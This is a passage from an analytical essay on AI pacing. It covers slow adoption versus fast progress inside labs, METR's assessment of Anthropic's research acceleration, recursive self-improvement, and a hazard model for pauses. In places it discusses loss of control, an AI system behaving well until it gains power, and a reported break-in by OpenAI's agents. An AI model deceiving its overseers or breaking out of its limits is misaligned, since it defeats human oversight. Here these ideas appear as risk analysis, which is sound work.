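| Invention | Researchers develop new methods, such as large language models | Computing power, cost and a habit of crowding around popular ideas |
| Innovation | Companies turn the methods into products | Making products reliable enough for real work |
| Adoption | People and firms decide to use the products | Learning new skills and changing routines |
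| Diffusion | Use spreads, and organisations, laws and customs change to suit it | Getting many people to agree on the changes |

AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, but developing them took more than two decades because their mistakes can kill people. Adoption can be slower still. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor point out that air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not modernising it.

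Suppose a new method takes 2 years to develop, turning it into products takes another 3, early adoption takes 5, and reorganising the economy takes 15, for a total of 25 years. If invention became ten times as fast, the total would still be more than 23 years. In practice the stages overlap, but faster invention can't shorten the total much unless AI speeds up the other stages too.

### Electricity in factories

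The essay's main historical example is electric power. Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station in 1882, but the economic historian Paul David found that electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years. A typical factory had a steam engine that drove all its machines through overhead shafts and belts. Owners who merely replaced the engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, arranged the building around the flow of work, and changed how they hired and trained people. Devine (1983) draws on accounts by engineers and entrepreneurs of the period and concludes that these improvements in organisation mattered more than the energy saved.

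However, *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), a study of North Carolina from 1905 to 1926, finds that electricity substantially raised manufacturers' output and productivity. Some factories therefore seem to have gained a great deal while national statistics still showed little. A few early adopters of AI could similarly become powerful long before the rest of the economy changed. Average wages rose in the electrified factories, but workers received a smaller share of the output. A smaller share for workers is one of the signs of gradual erosion that Kulveit and colleagues propose to track.

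### What the view implies for each route

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, lawmakers have time to learn from experience. If an application of AI took 15 years to spread, a legislature that needs two years to pass a law could amend it several times in that period. Regulators have already done something like this with self-driving cars. Cruise, which put its cars on the road aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind its more cautious rival Waymo.

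Accidents would also tend to stay small enough to correct. Epic, a medical software company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, partly because its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In real use it missed two thirds of cases. This harmed patients, but other hospitals could learn from the failure. Organisations do sometimes adopt a tool before anyone has tested it properly, as happened here.

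Narayanan and Kapoor apply similar reasoning to loss of control. An organisation would give an AI system important decisions only after it had proved reliable at minor ones, so a system that broke rules or took instructions too literally would fail early, before it could do much harm. Catastrophic misalignment is a catastrophe caused by an AI system acting against its makers' or users' intentions. They call this risk speculative, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the question, much as further measurements settled whether a particular asteroid would hit the Earth.

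The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents partly supports this view, because the agents' faults came to light while the damage was still small. But the harm happened during development, not use. A system that behaved well until it had enough power would also pass the early trials. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, and expect advances in AI to make it easier to detect as well as to commit.

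The view applies much less to war between states, because the essay explicitly excludes military AI. It argues only that countries have little reason to race each other into careless civilian use, since most of the harm from accidents would fall on their own citizens. It compares civilian AI to nuclear power, which never produced an arms race like the one over nuclear weapons. The harm isn't always local, though, since the Chernobyl disaster spread fallout across much of Europe. By excluding military AI, the essay also leaves out the automated army that Amodei fears a small group could use to seize power.

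Narayanan and Kapoor take the milder forms of gradual erosion more seriously. They expect inequality, mass surveillance, the decline of the free press and the concentration of power to matter more than sudden catastrophes, although they doubt that these harms threaten humanity's existence. They also expect many jobs to become jobs supervising AI, because poorly supervised systems would make too many costly mistakes. Kulveit and colleagues instead expect competition to push people out of decision-making. Which outcome occurs may depend on whether supervision is still worth paying for once AI systems make fewer mistakes than their supervisors.

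### Wide use and deep reliance

In August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product, 40% of American adults used generative AI. Personal computers had reached only 20% within three years. But most people used generative AI rarely, and it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. It raised labour productivity by an estimated 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that people got about 25% more done in the hours they used it.

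Businesses have adopted AI more slowly. In the US Census Bureau's regular survey, the share of firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from about 4% in autumn 2023 to just under 10% in August 2025. That is fast growth from a low base, and a firm that answers yes may use AI for only one task.

Narayanan and Kapoor stress that people can have access to a product without changing how they work. Almost a year after OpenAI gave ChatGPT "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used one on a given day. Most American doctors told the American Medical Association that they used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, but these were mostly curious people trying it out. According to the guide,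 it took roughly another year to reach 200 million.

These figures predate the more capable agents of 2026, so reliance is probably deeper now. Even so, *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), a talk in the November newsletter How to Think About Technology, describes people as taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable".

Hours of use may also become a worse measure of reliance as agents improve. Someone who spends five minutes instructing an agent that then works all day has used AI for five minutes but relies on it for a day's work. A better measure would be how much of an organisation's work would stop if the system were switched off.

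Adoption could also speed up. New companies can organise themselves around AI from the start, as new factories did around electric motors, and take customers from older firms that are slow to change. AI agents might do some of the reorganising by rewriting old software or training staff. Both could shorten the later stages, but neither would remove the need for regulators' approval or public trust.

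AI researchers expect a long gap between capability and full adoption. In the survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the researchers' median date for full automation of labour was 2116, which is 69 years after their median date for human-level AI. The date for full automation was 48 years earlier than in the previous survey, so their estimate of the gap is not very stable.

### Resilience instead of restriction

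Narayanan and Kapoor expect harm to arise mostly where people use AI, so they want to put most defences there. They favour resilience, which means preparing society to limit damage from shocks and recover from them. For example, a request for a persuasive email looks the same to a model whether the email is for an advertisement or a fraud, but email filters, secure browsers and staff training can stop many frauds whoever wrote the message. Governments could also fund early-warning systems, require companies to report incidents, and protect whistleblowers.

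Kapoor and Narayanan oppose nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for instance by requiring licences or banning the publication of model weights. They argue that the necessary knowledge is already widespread and costs keep falling, so enforcement would have to become steadily harsher. If everyone depended on a few approved models, a single flaw could affect everyone, and the companies controlling those models would gain power. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they add that openly available models are only months behind the best private ones, so restrictions would delay access by a few months at most.

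This is a better argument against restricting access than against pacing. Restricting access to a leading model gains only the time other developers need to catch up. Slowing the leading developers could gain more time if the others depend on copying them, or less if the others overtake them.

Building resilience can also conflict with controlling superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor would cautiously encourage competition and open models, which spread power and give defenders better tools. They acknowledge that doing so could make a superintelligent system harder to control if one ever existed. Most of their other proposals would help whichever view is right.

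### Attackers don't wait for adoption

The journalist Derek Thompson accepts much of this account of the economy but not of the risks. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's summary, he argues in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that AI is abnormal partly because dangerous abilities can emerge that even its developers didn't foresee, and that this could justify government bans on the sale of some products.

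An attacker can skip most of the stages in the table. Suppose an attacker in the earlier illustration needs only the 2 years of invention and 3 months to build a tool. Making invention ten times as fast would cut the time before an attack from 27 months to about 5, but would barely change when the whole economy felt the effects.

Kapoor and Narayanan agree that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, but argue that the danger of misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. Automated tools that anyone could download have found software flaws on a superhuman scale for years. Defenders used these tools to repair their own systems, and they had better access to those systems than attackers did. A biological attack also requires materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous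 materials without restricting AI.

Kapoor and Narayanan don't promise a smooth transition. In the early years of the internet, teenagers took down major shopping sites, and the two think schools, hospitals and power grids now face real danger. They also concede that governments have done little to prepare.

One difficulty with this reply is that installing defences is itself a form of adoption, which Kapoor and Narayanan say organisations do slowly. A hospital has to find money for new software, test it and train its staff, while an attacker can use a new model the day it appears. Slow diffusion therefore protects people from careless use of AI but also delays their protection from attackers. Kapoor and Narayanan accept one modest remedy, testing models before release so that defenders have more time to prepare.

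### AI that builds AI

An AI company can also use its own systems to build the next model without waiting for customers or a licence, and its engineers already understand those systems. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay from the blog Second Thoughts, identifies this as the main difference between *AI as Normal Technology* and *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI 2027 team expects AI to start improving itself within 2 to 10 years and to become so capable that present estimates of its limits no longer apply.

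Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI system. Better code can't make a drug trial finish sooner, give the system legal authority or reveal what a company's staff know but have never written down. They think people should keep such limits in place.

But they admit in a footnote to the guide that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens. In a July 2026 keynote, published as *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said their framework holds unless something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. He urged researchers to take that possibility seriously, but argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. He may well be right about jobs, but a system could escape its developer's control without putting anyone out of work.

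AI already does a growing share of AI research, although *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds that the most extreme kind of runaway growth is harder to reach than recent models implied. Growth far short of that extreme could still leave the rest of society a long way behind.

### Fast inside companies, slow outside

Both sides could therefore be partly right, because AI might advance very quickly inside a few companies while most offices, hospitals and legislatures change slowly. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, from the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about AI expect human-level systems soon but think those systems will take a very long time to transform the world.

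Cotra contrasts this with the classic picture of a fast takeoff, in which AI becomes vastly superhuman within months of fully automating AI research, while physical technology barely improves. The AI then needs only months, or perhaps days, to create technologies that would have taken people centuries. During the first phase, people outside the AI companies might see ordinary economic growth and low unemployment, just as they would if AI were a normal technology. Slow economic change is therefore weak evidence against a fast takeoff.

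Some people find this combination more worrying than fast progress everywhere. Voters who saw little change in their own lives would have little reason to demand new laws, and defenders would be preparing for systems several generations out of date. Meanwhile, the company with the best systems, or a government that took them over, might gain an enormous military advantage. Cotra argues that a six-month lead in AI could give a country a decisive advantage if it became a lead of centuries in weapons technology. If the company lost control of its systems, few people outside it would know enough to help.

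Slow change outside AI companies would also hinder people who tried to use such systems to take power, and systems that tried to take it themselves. Drones need factories, and factories need materials, electricity and workers or robots. But this protection is weaker against attacks through the internet, because computers are already connected and many are poorly defended. It could also disappear quickly if AI sped up manufacturing. Outsiders would get little warning from employment and productivity figures, so they would need to know how fast research was moving inside the companies.

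## How fast capability is growing and whether it is accelerating

AI companies can see how fast their own research is moving, while outsiders rely on published test scores, prices and whatever internal figures the companies release. In November 2026, after eleven weeks inside Anthropic, METR reported that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. If the doubling time of capability, d, halved everywhere, the growth during a response lag of length L, 2^(L/d), would be squared. A measure that would have grown 11-fold while a legislature wrote a law would instead grow more than 100-fold.

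### Time horizons

To measure AI models' time horizons, METR pays people to do the same tasks and times them. In one example from the newsletter Understanding AI, human programmers took about eight hours to speed up a program that tests trading strategies. GPT-2 could handle tasks that take people about two seconds, and GPT-5 could handle tasks that take them about three hours, so METR can compare very weak and very strong models on one scale.

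A five-hour time horizon means that a model can replace about five hours of one person's continuous work half the time, not that it can work alone for five hours (METR, 2026). It usually finishes much faster. The estimates are rough. For Claude Opus 4.5, the 95% confidence interval ran from under 2 hours to more than 20. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. In January, Cotra had guessed that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. By March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her software forecasts already looked much too conservative, but that METR's test had too few long tasks to distinguish the latest models with much precision.

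Kinniment and colleagues added much longer and more open-ended tasks for their November update. Long tasks are hard to use because timing an expert on a three-month task costs three months' pay, and models may have improved a good deal by the time the expert finishes. Open-ended tasks are also hard to use because a person has to judge the results. Newsroom America points out that the lack of an automatic check affects training too. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, works well in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was right. The abilities that are easiest to test are therefore also the easiest to train, so test scores probably overstate progress on other abilities.

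Witkin's *Against the METR graph* criticised the design of METR's original test. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) later tried to measure the gap between benchmark results and practical use, using data that OpenAI and Google released about AI use inside their own companies. The best benchmark scores of September 2026 convert to a time horizon of about 27 hours at 80% reliability, while the company data imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Comparing the same models narrows the gap, but the benchmark figures are still 33 and 41 times higher. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than expected from the benchmark trend.

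Naam discusses the objection that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. This could matter a lot, because if a fifth of tasks are impossible at every length, even a perfect model would barely reach 80% success. He also considers whether Anthropic, which has released less data, might be far ahead. But neither objection explains why the benchmark trend should apply to ordinary work without adjustment.

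### Combined test scores and falling prices

A single test is useful only for a short time. Two models that both score 0% may differ greatly in ability, and so may two that both score 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, therefore combine many tests into one scale, the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assume roughly that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

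where C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty and a is how sharply scores rise with ability. Models that have taken some of the same tests link easy tests to hard ones, so the index can compare models that have no test in common.

The units have no natural meaning. If a is 1, one extra unit of ability raises a score from 50% to 73%, and another raises it to 88%. A different formula would produce a different scale, and steady growth on one scale could look like acceleration on another. The research group Epoch AI looked for acceleration on four measures by fitting several curves to past data and checking which best predicted results left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three: the index, the time horizon and a set of mathematics tests. Epoch AI attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. All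 three rely heavily on problems with checkable answers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem.

Falling prices measure how quickly an existing ability becomes available to more people. If costs keep falling 40-fold a year, the rate OpenAI estimated in late 2025, a task that costs $1 million to run today would cost $25,000 in a year and $625 in two. Prices are a poor guide to the most capable systems, but they matter for misuse because they determine how many people can afford a dangerous ability.

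### Pretraining loss

Companies train a language model in two main stages. They first pretrain it to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to teach it to solve problems and behave as a useful assistant. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text after the first stage, and perplexity is the same quantity in another form. No model predicts text perfectly, so loss can still distinguish between models that have all passed the same tests.

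The figures that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published on 22 November with his proposal for shared standards run from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased model. His counterpart at Anthropic replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own curve and called loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss leaves out everything that reinforcement learning adds. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists his examples, which use AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

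| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. Of GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-4.5, GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss, but it scores 12 points below o3. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan adds that a company can shift its loss figure by changing how it organises training or formats the test. Each company also measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their levels.

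Anthropic published charts that included three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors and scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed the same day that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had each taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Much of Anthropic's progress must therefore have come from better methods.

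### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of how fast an AI company is moving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026), the team was equivalent to two and a half full-time investigators and was at the company between 12 August and 29 October. The investigators held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The investigators also saw scores for unreleased models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that they neither requested nor received access to those models.

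METR found that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, the last year brought about as much progress as two earlier years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that adding the latest unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7.

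Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or that the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

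METR guesses that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably helped start it in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, but researchers described "signs of life".

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. Partway through the review, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities. METR disclosed that one member of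 its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

Outsiders can check part of the 1.9 figure against public models, but they cannot check the 80%. Anthropic was also less certain of its estimates than its public statements suggested. In August, it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In its private report, according to Brinsa, the company put its central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. In a separate review, METR (2026) thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

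### How AI research could feed on itself

AI becomes more capable when companies train it with more computing power or find methods that get more out of the same amount. If more capable AI finds such methods sooner, and those methods produce still more capable AI, progress can reinforce itself. This feedback loop drives recursive self-improvement.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' speed. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. If training compute grows no faster than before, better methods must supply all the extra progress. If methods previously supplied half of all progress, they must now improve three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If people and computing power matter equally, tripling the rate of improvement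 takes nine times as much labour. Cotra also allows for new methods becoming harder to find, and suggests that AI may now be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, while staff there informally report about twelve times.

People's reports of how much AI speeds up their work are poor evidence by themselves. In an experiment in early 2025, METR (2026) found that software developers took 19% longer when they used AI, but believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR thinks AI probably does speed developers up now, but its later data is weak because the mix of participants changed.

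Anthropic's code records suggest a smaller effect. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, assumed that coding had taken up half of a researcher's time and that AI sped up nothing else. Eight times as much code would then make a researcher about 2.8 times as productive (the square root of 8), but research as a whole only about 1.8 times as fast, because experiments also need computing power. If AI writes nearly twice as much code as a person would for the same job, the researcher's gain falls to about twofold. Kwa's figures are lower than Cotra's partly because they cover only coding help and earlier models.

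Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much credit AI deserves. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but a company whose researchers have more ideas also has reason to spend more computing power on testing them. Tadepalli uses a model in which

research progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the acceleration, which cuts AI's share from 80% to about 44%. The accounting seems right, but AI would still be the reason the extra experiments were worth running. The argument also depends on Anthropic being able to obtain enough chips at a reasonable price.

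### What could stop the loop

The loop speeds up only if research effort grows faster than the difficulty of finding new methods. Imagine that AI methods take six months to double in efficiency. Each doubling provides better AI researchers but also uses up some of the easier discoveries. The time that later doublings take depends on which effect is stronger:

| After each doubling | First doubling | Third doubling | Fifth doubling | Total for all five |
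|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort grows 25% more than difficulty | 6 months | 3.8 months | 2.5 months | 20 months |
| Both grow equally | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 30 months |
| Difficulty grows 25% more than effort | 6 months | 9.4 months | 14.6 months | 49 months |

Diminishing returns increase the difficulty. A shortage of computing power reduces the effort, because twice as many AI researchers sharing the same chips achieve only about 1.4 times as much if labour and computing power matter equally. Experiments that take a fixed time also limit how fast progress can go. If training and testing a new model took three months however clever the researchers were, the doublings in the top row would stop getting shorter after the fourth, and progress would continue at twice its original speed.

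Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, Anthropic redacted the details. Kwa notes that computing power has been tripling every year. By the formula above, this would raise the rate of research progress about 1.6-fold a year even if labour stayed the same, before accounting for discoveries becoming harder to make. A shortage of computing power looks more likely if investors lose confidence or chip factories can't keep up.

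### A temporary speed-up or a continuing one

The best reason to think the speed-up is temporary is that it may come largely from companies shifting training compute to reinforcement learning. A company that used 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning could raise that share to 50%, a 50-fold increase, without buying more chips. After that, it could at most double the share. Epoch AI's finding that reasoning models drove the earlier acceleration fits this explanation, since companies make them largely through reinforcement learning. So does METR's view that factors other than AI contributed in late 2025. If this shift is the main cause, growth should slow once companies can no longer raise the share much.

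But reinforcement learning can't explain a fall in pretraining loss, which companies measure before reinforcement learning begins. The sharp fall in loss for Anthropic's November model therefore suggests that other methods are improving quickly too. This evidence comes from only one model, and Anthropic chose when and how to publish the figure.

Revenue growth is weaker evidence of continuing acceleration than it seems. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold. Combined growth speeds up as Anthropic becomes a larger share of the total, even if neither company accelerates. The revenue does pay for more chips, which helps keep the loop going.

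Recent forecasts have also been too low. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies AI progress closely, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. His error is a reason to distrust confident predictions of a slowdown, but it doesn't show that the acceleration will last.

Naam's data are compatible with a real speed-up at Anthropic. An assistant that often fails at tasks longer than 12 minutes can still save a researcher time if its failures are easy to spot and discard. Such an assistant speeds up research while people choose the problems and check the results. Full recursive self-improvement would require AI to do that work too, and METR's tests suggest AI is still weak at judgement.

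The evidence that Anthropic sped up on checkable tasks over the past year is fairly strong, but the evidence that it will keep accelerating is weaker. A one-time increase in pace would make the AECI line steeper but leave it straight, while a self-reinforcing loop would make it curve upward. One year of models from one company gives too few points to tell the difference. More data may come soon. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents and how the company divides its computing power. oaoage reports that Anthropic also plans to share data with OpenAI and other developers.

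## How much safety a month of delay buys

If research inside AI companies now moves twice as fast, each month of delay gives up twice as much progress as before. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much safer AI becomes during it. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model to calculate this tradeoff for the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that beats top experts at virtually all mental work. The main unknown is safety productivity, or how much a month of safety research lowers later danger.

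### Hazard, pace and knowledge

The hazard is the chance per month that people lose control of AI, given that they haven't lost it yet. Gan writes it as

λ = (h + k × v) × e^(−S),

where h is the state hazard of running the current AI system for a month, k is the step hazard of gaining one unit of capability, v is the pace in units of capability per month, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Both h and k rise as AI becomes more capable. Knowledge reduces both kinds of hazard in the same proportion, and each additional 0.69 of S halves them. Adding up the hazard over every month gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

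Suppose the next stretch of AI progress carries a state hazard of 0.01 a month and a total step hazard of 0.10. If it takes 10 months, the state hazard adds up to 0.10 and the cumulative hazard is 0.20, an 18% chance of catastrophe. If it takes 20 months, the state hazard doubles to 0.20, but the step hazard stays at 0.10 because AI advances just as far. That brings the cumulative hazard to 0.30, a 26% chance. The slower path is safer only if what researchers learn along the way cuts the 20-month path's cumulative hazard by more than a third.

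In one of Gan's examples, a company cuts capability research from 50% of its computing power to 7.7%, so the whole period takes 30 months instead of 18. If safety research achieves nothing, the risk rises from 75% to about 80%.

This conclusion assumes that k does not depend on pace. In Gan's model, haste does harm only by leaving less time to build up knowledge. If a rushed training run is more dangerous in itself, k would rise with v, and slowing down could help even if nobody learned anything that applied to later systems.

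### A year's pause, worked through

Gan's main scenario starts from a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed over 18 months. That corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386, since 1 − e^(−1.386) = 0.75. If the company pauses for a year at the start and safety research continues at its usual rate, the research removes 8.3% of all later hazard each month. Over twelve months, this reduces the later hazard to 0.356 times its original value, from 1.386 to 0.493.

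The pause also adds some danger, because the existing system stays in use. That system is fairly safe, with a state hazard of about 0.002 a month, so the year adds only 0.018. The total hazard is about 0.51, which gives a 40% chance of catastrophe.

The 75%, the 18 months and the 40% are judgments by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*. Its *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) offers them "for the sake of example" and says the group is highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. Gan worked backwards to get the 8.3%, rather than measuring it, by finding the productivity at which a year's pause would lower the risk from 75% to 40%. But the AI Futures Project had given the 40% for a different policy, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it.

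The example therefore shows how good safety research would have to be for a year's pause to nearly halve the risk, and isn't evidence that a pause would do so. At 8.3% a month, research removes 64% of later hazard in a year, which is a demanding standard.

Many people also think the starting risk is much lower. Gan cites a 25% estimate of AI takeover by 2100 from the forecasting group Samotsvety, and surveys in which the median AI researcher gave 5 to 10%. Gan reran the scenario at 25%, 10% and 5%, assuming that a pause cuts the hazard in the same proportion. On that assumption, a year's pause lowers a 25% risk to about 10%, a 10% risk to about 4% and a 5% risk to about 2%. The relative improvement hardly changes, but the gain shrinks from 35 percentage points in the original scenario to about 3 when the starting risk is 5%. Patients and customers would still wait just as long for better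 AI.

### When delay stops paying

A short delay lowers the total risk if

m × A > w,

where m is the share of later hazard that a month of research removes, A is the cumulative hazard still to come, and w is the monthly hazard of standing still. At the start of Gan's scenario, A is 1.386 and w is 0.00235, so research needs to remove only about 0.2% of later hazard a month. By month 16, much less danger remains to be prevented and standing still is 37 times as hazardous. Research then needs to remove about 9% a month.

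The table applies Gan's formulas to a 12-month pause at each of these dates. Without a pause, the risk is 75%. The figures are for the case where the company has no more computing power after the pause than before it.

| Later hazard removed per month | Risk with a pause at the start | Risk with a pause at month 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76% | 91% |
| 2% | 67% | 88% |
| 5% | 54% | 83% |
| 8.3% | 40% | 77% |
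| 15% | 19% | 66% |

An early pause does little harm even if safety research fails completely, whereas a late one does more good than harm only if the research is very productive. But a small reduction in risk may not be worth a year's delay. McAleese guesses that a year of alignment research lowers the risk by about one percentage point. From a starting risk of 75%, that would correspond to a productivity of roughly 0.4% a month, about a twentieth of the figure in Gan's main scenario.

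In practice, companies would keep buying chips during a pause. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so a company would come back from a year's pause with four times as much. An early pause then lowers the risk by 4.7 points even if safety research is useless, because the company passes more quickly through the levels at which its systems are most dangerous. A pause beginning in month 15 still raises the risk, by 7.7 points. The benefit of an early pause again depends on step hazard being unaffected by pace. It could disappear if the rapid catch-up made each advance more dangerous, which is the usual worry about a compute overhang.

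Low productivity in safety research can also make a strict safety rule counterproductive. Gan simulates a company that slows down whenever its hazard would exceed a fixed monthly limit. If safety research is only a quarter as productive as in the main scenario, the company falls 52 months behind schedule and the total risk rises by 20 points, because even a low monthly hazard adds up over the extra months.

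The same uncertainty limits what a government can promise. Suppose it promises to keep the hazard below about 0.05 a month and to delay no advance by more than a year, so that a rival can't catch up. In the main scenario, the final system's hazard would be 57 times that limit without safety knowledge, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. With all the company's computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and all of them take 17.2. The government has 30 months, so it can't keep both promises if research is less than 57% as productive as assumed.

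Even at that threshold, no computing power is left for building the system. Gan's best workable plan needs 69% of the assumed productivity. In that plan, the company spends the first year only on safety research, then repeats its original development schedule while all its spare computing power still goes to safety. At that productivity the plan leaves an 8% risk, but customers get no service for 30 months. Both thresholds are the same at starting risks of 25%, 10% and 5% if the government tightens its monthly limit in proportion.

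A company can also do more safety research without delaying development. When Gan models this by moving computing power from customers to safety research, the risk falls by 29 points. But Gan assumes that computing power can't fully replace time, since 20 times as much would make safety research only 2.7 times as fast. If extra computing power helped more than that, the case for delay would be weaker.

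### Early and late pauses

In the main scenario, the hazard at full speed rises from 0.005 a month at the start to 1.20 a month at the end. AI also speeds up its own development, so it covers the upper half of the capability range in the last three months, which carry three quarters of the danger. Gan assumed this pattern rather than deriving it from data. The AI Futures Project similarly suggests that the early stages of takeoff might be less risky than the later ones.

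In Gan's model, a company should usually pause early rather than save its pause for the dangerous months, because knowledge gained early protects every later system, and the systems of the last few months are too dangerous to keep running for another year. If the company moves its capability researchers' computing power to safety, a year's pause at the start cuts the risk from 75% to 15%, and no later start reduces it further.

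Waiting to pause becomes worthwhile under two conditions together. If safety research is three times as productive on the final system as on the first, and half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies by the end, the best time to start the pause in an 18-month period is month 9. Waiting until then lowers the risk only from 30%, the level with an immediate pause, to 27%. If the period lasts 36 months, the loss of old knowledge alone moves the best time to start to month 21.

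A company would also have trouble finding the right month to pause. It would not know that it was halfway through an 18-month takeoff, and progress would be speeding up. A company that aimed for month 9 and paused at month 16 would have done better to pause at once.

The AI Futures Project nevertheless wants most of the slowdown to come late, when, it argues, moving too fast is most dangerous and more capable AI could help with alignment and governance. The disagreement is partly about what happens during the pause. Gan assumes that the company keeps using its latest system, while the AI Futures Project would have a company withdraw a system it caught misbehaving and wait for a fix.

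If the company could remove all danger from its existing system during a pause at month 16, the risk in the 8.3% row of the table would fall from 77% to 55%. The early pause would still be safer, with a risk of 40%, unless safety research had become more productive by month 16.

Late learning is also more valuable if the danger continues after AI surpasses human experts. Gan's main scenario assumes that the danger ends at that point, perhaps because a system still under control could help align its successors. If the danger continues, knowledge gained just before that point protects people throughout the period that follows.

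### What researchers learn from current AI

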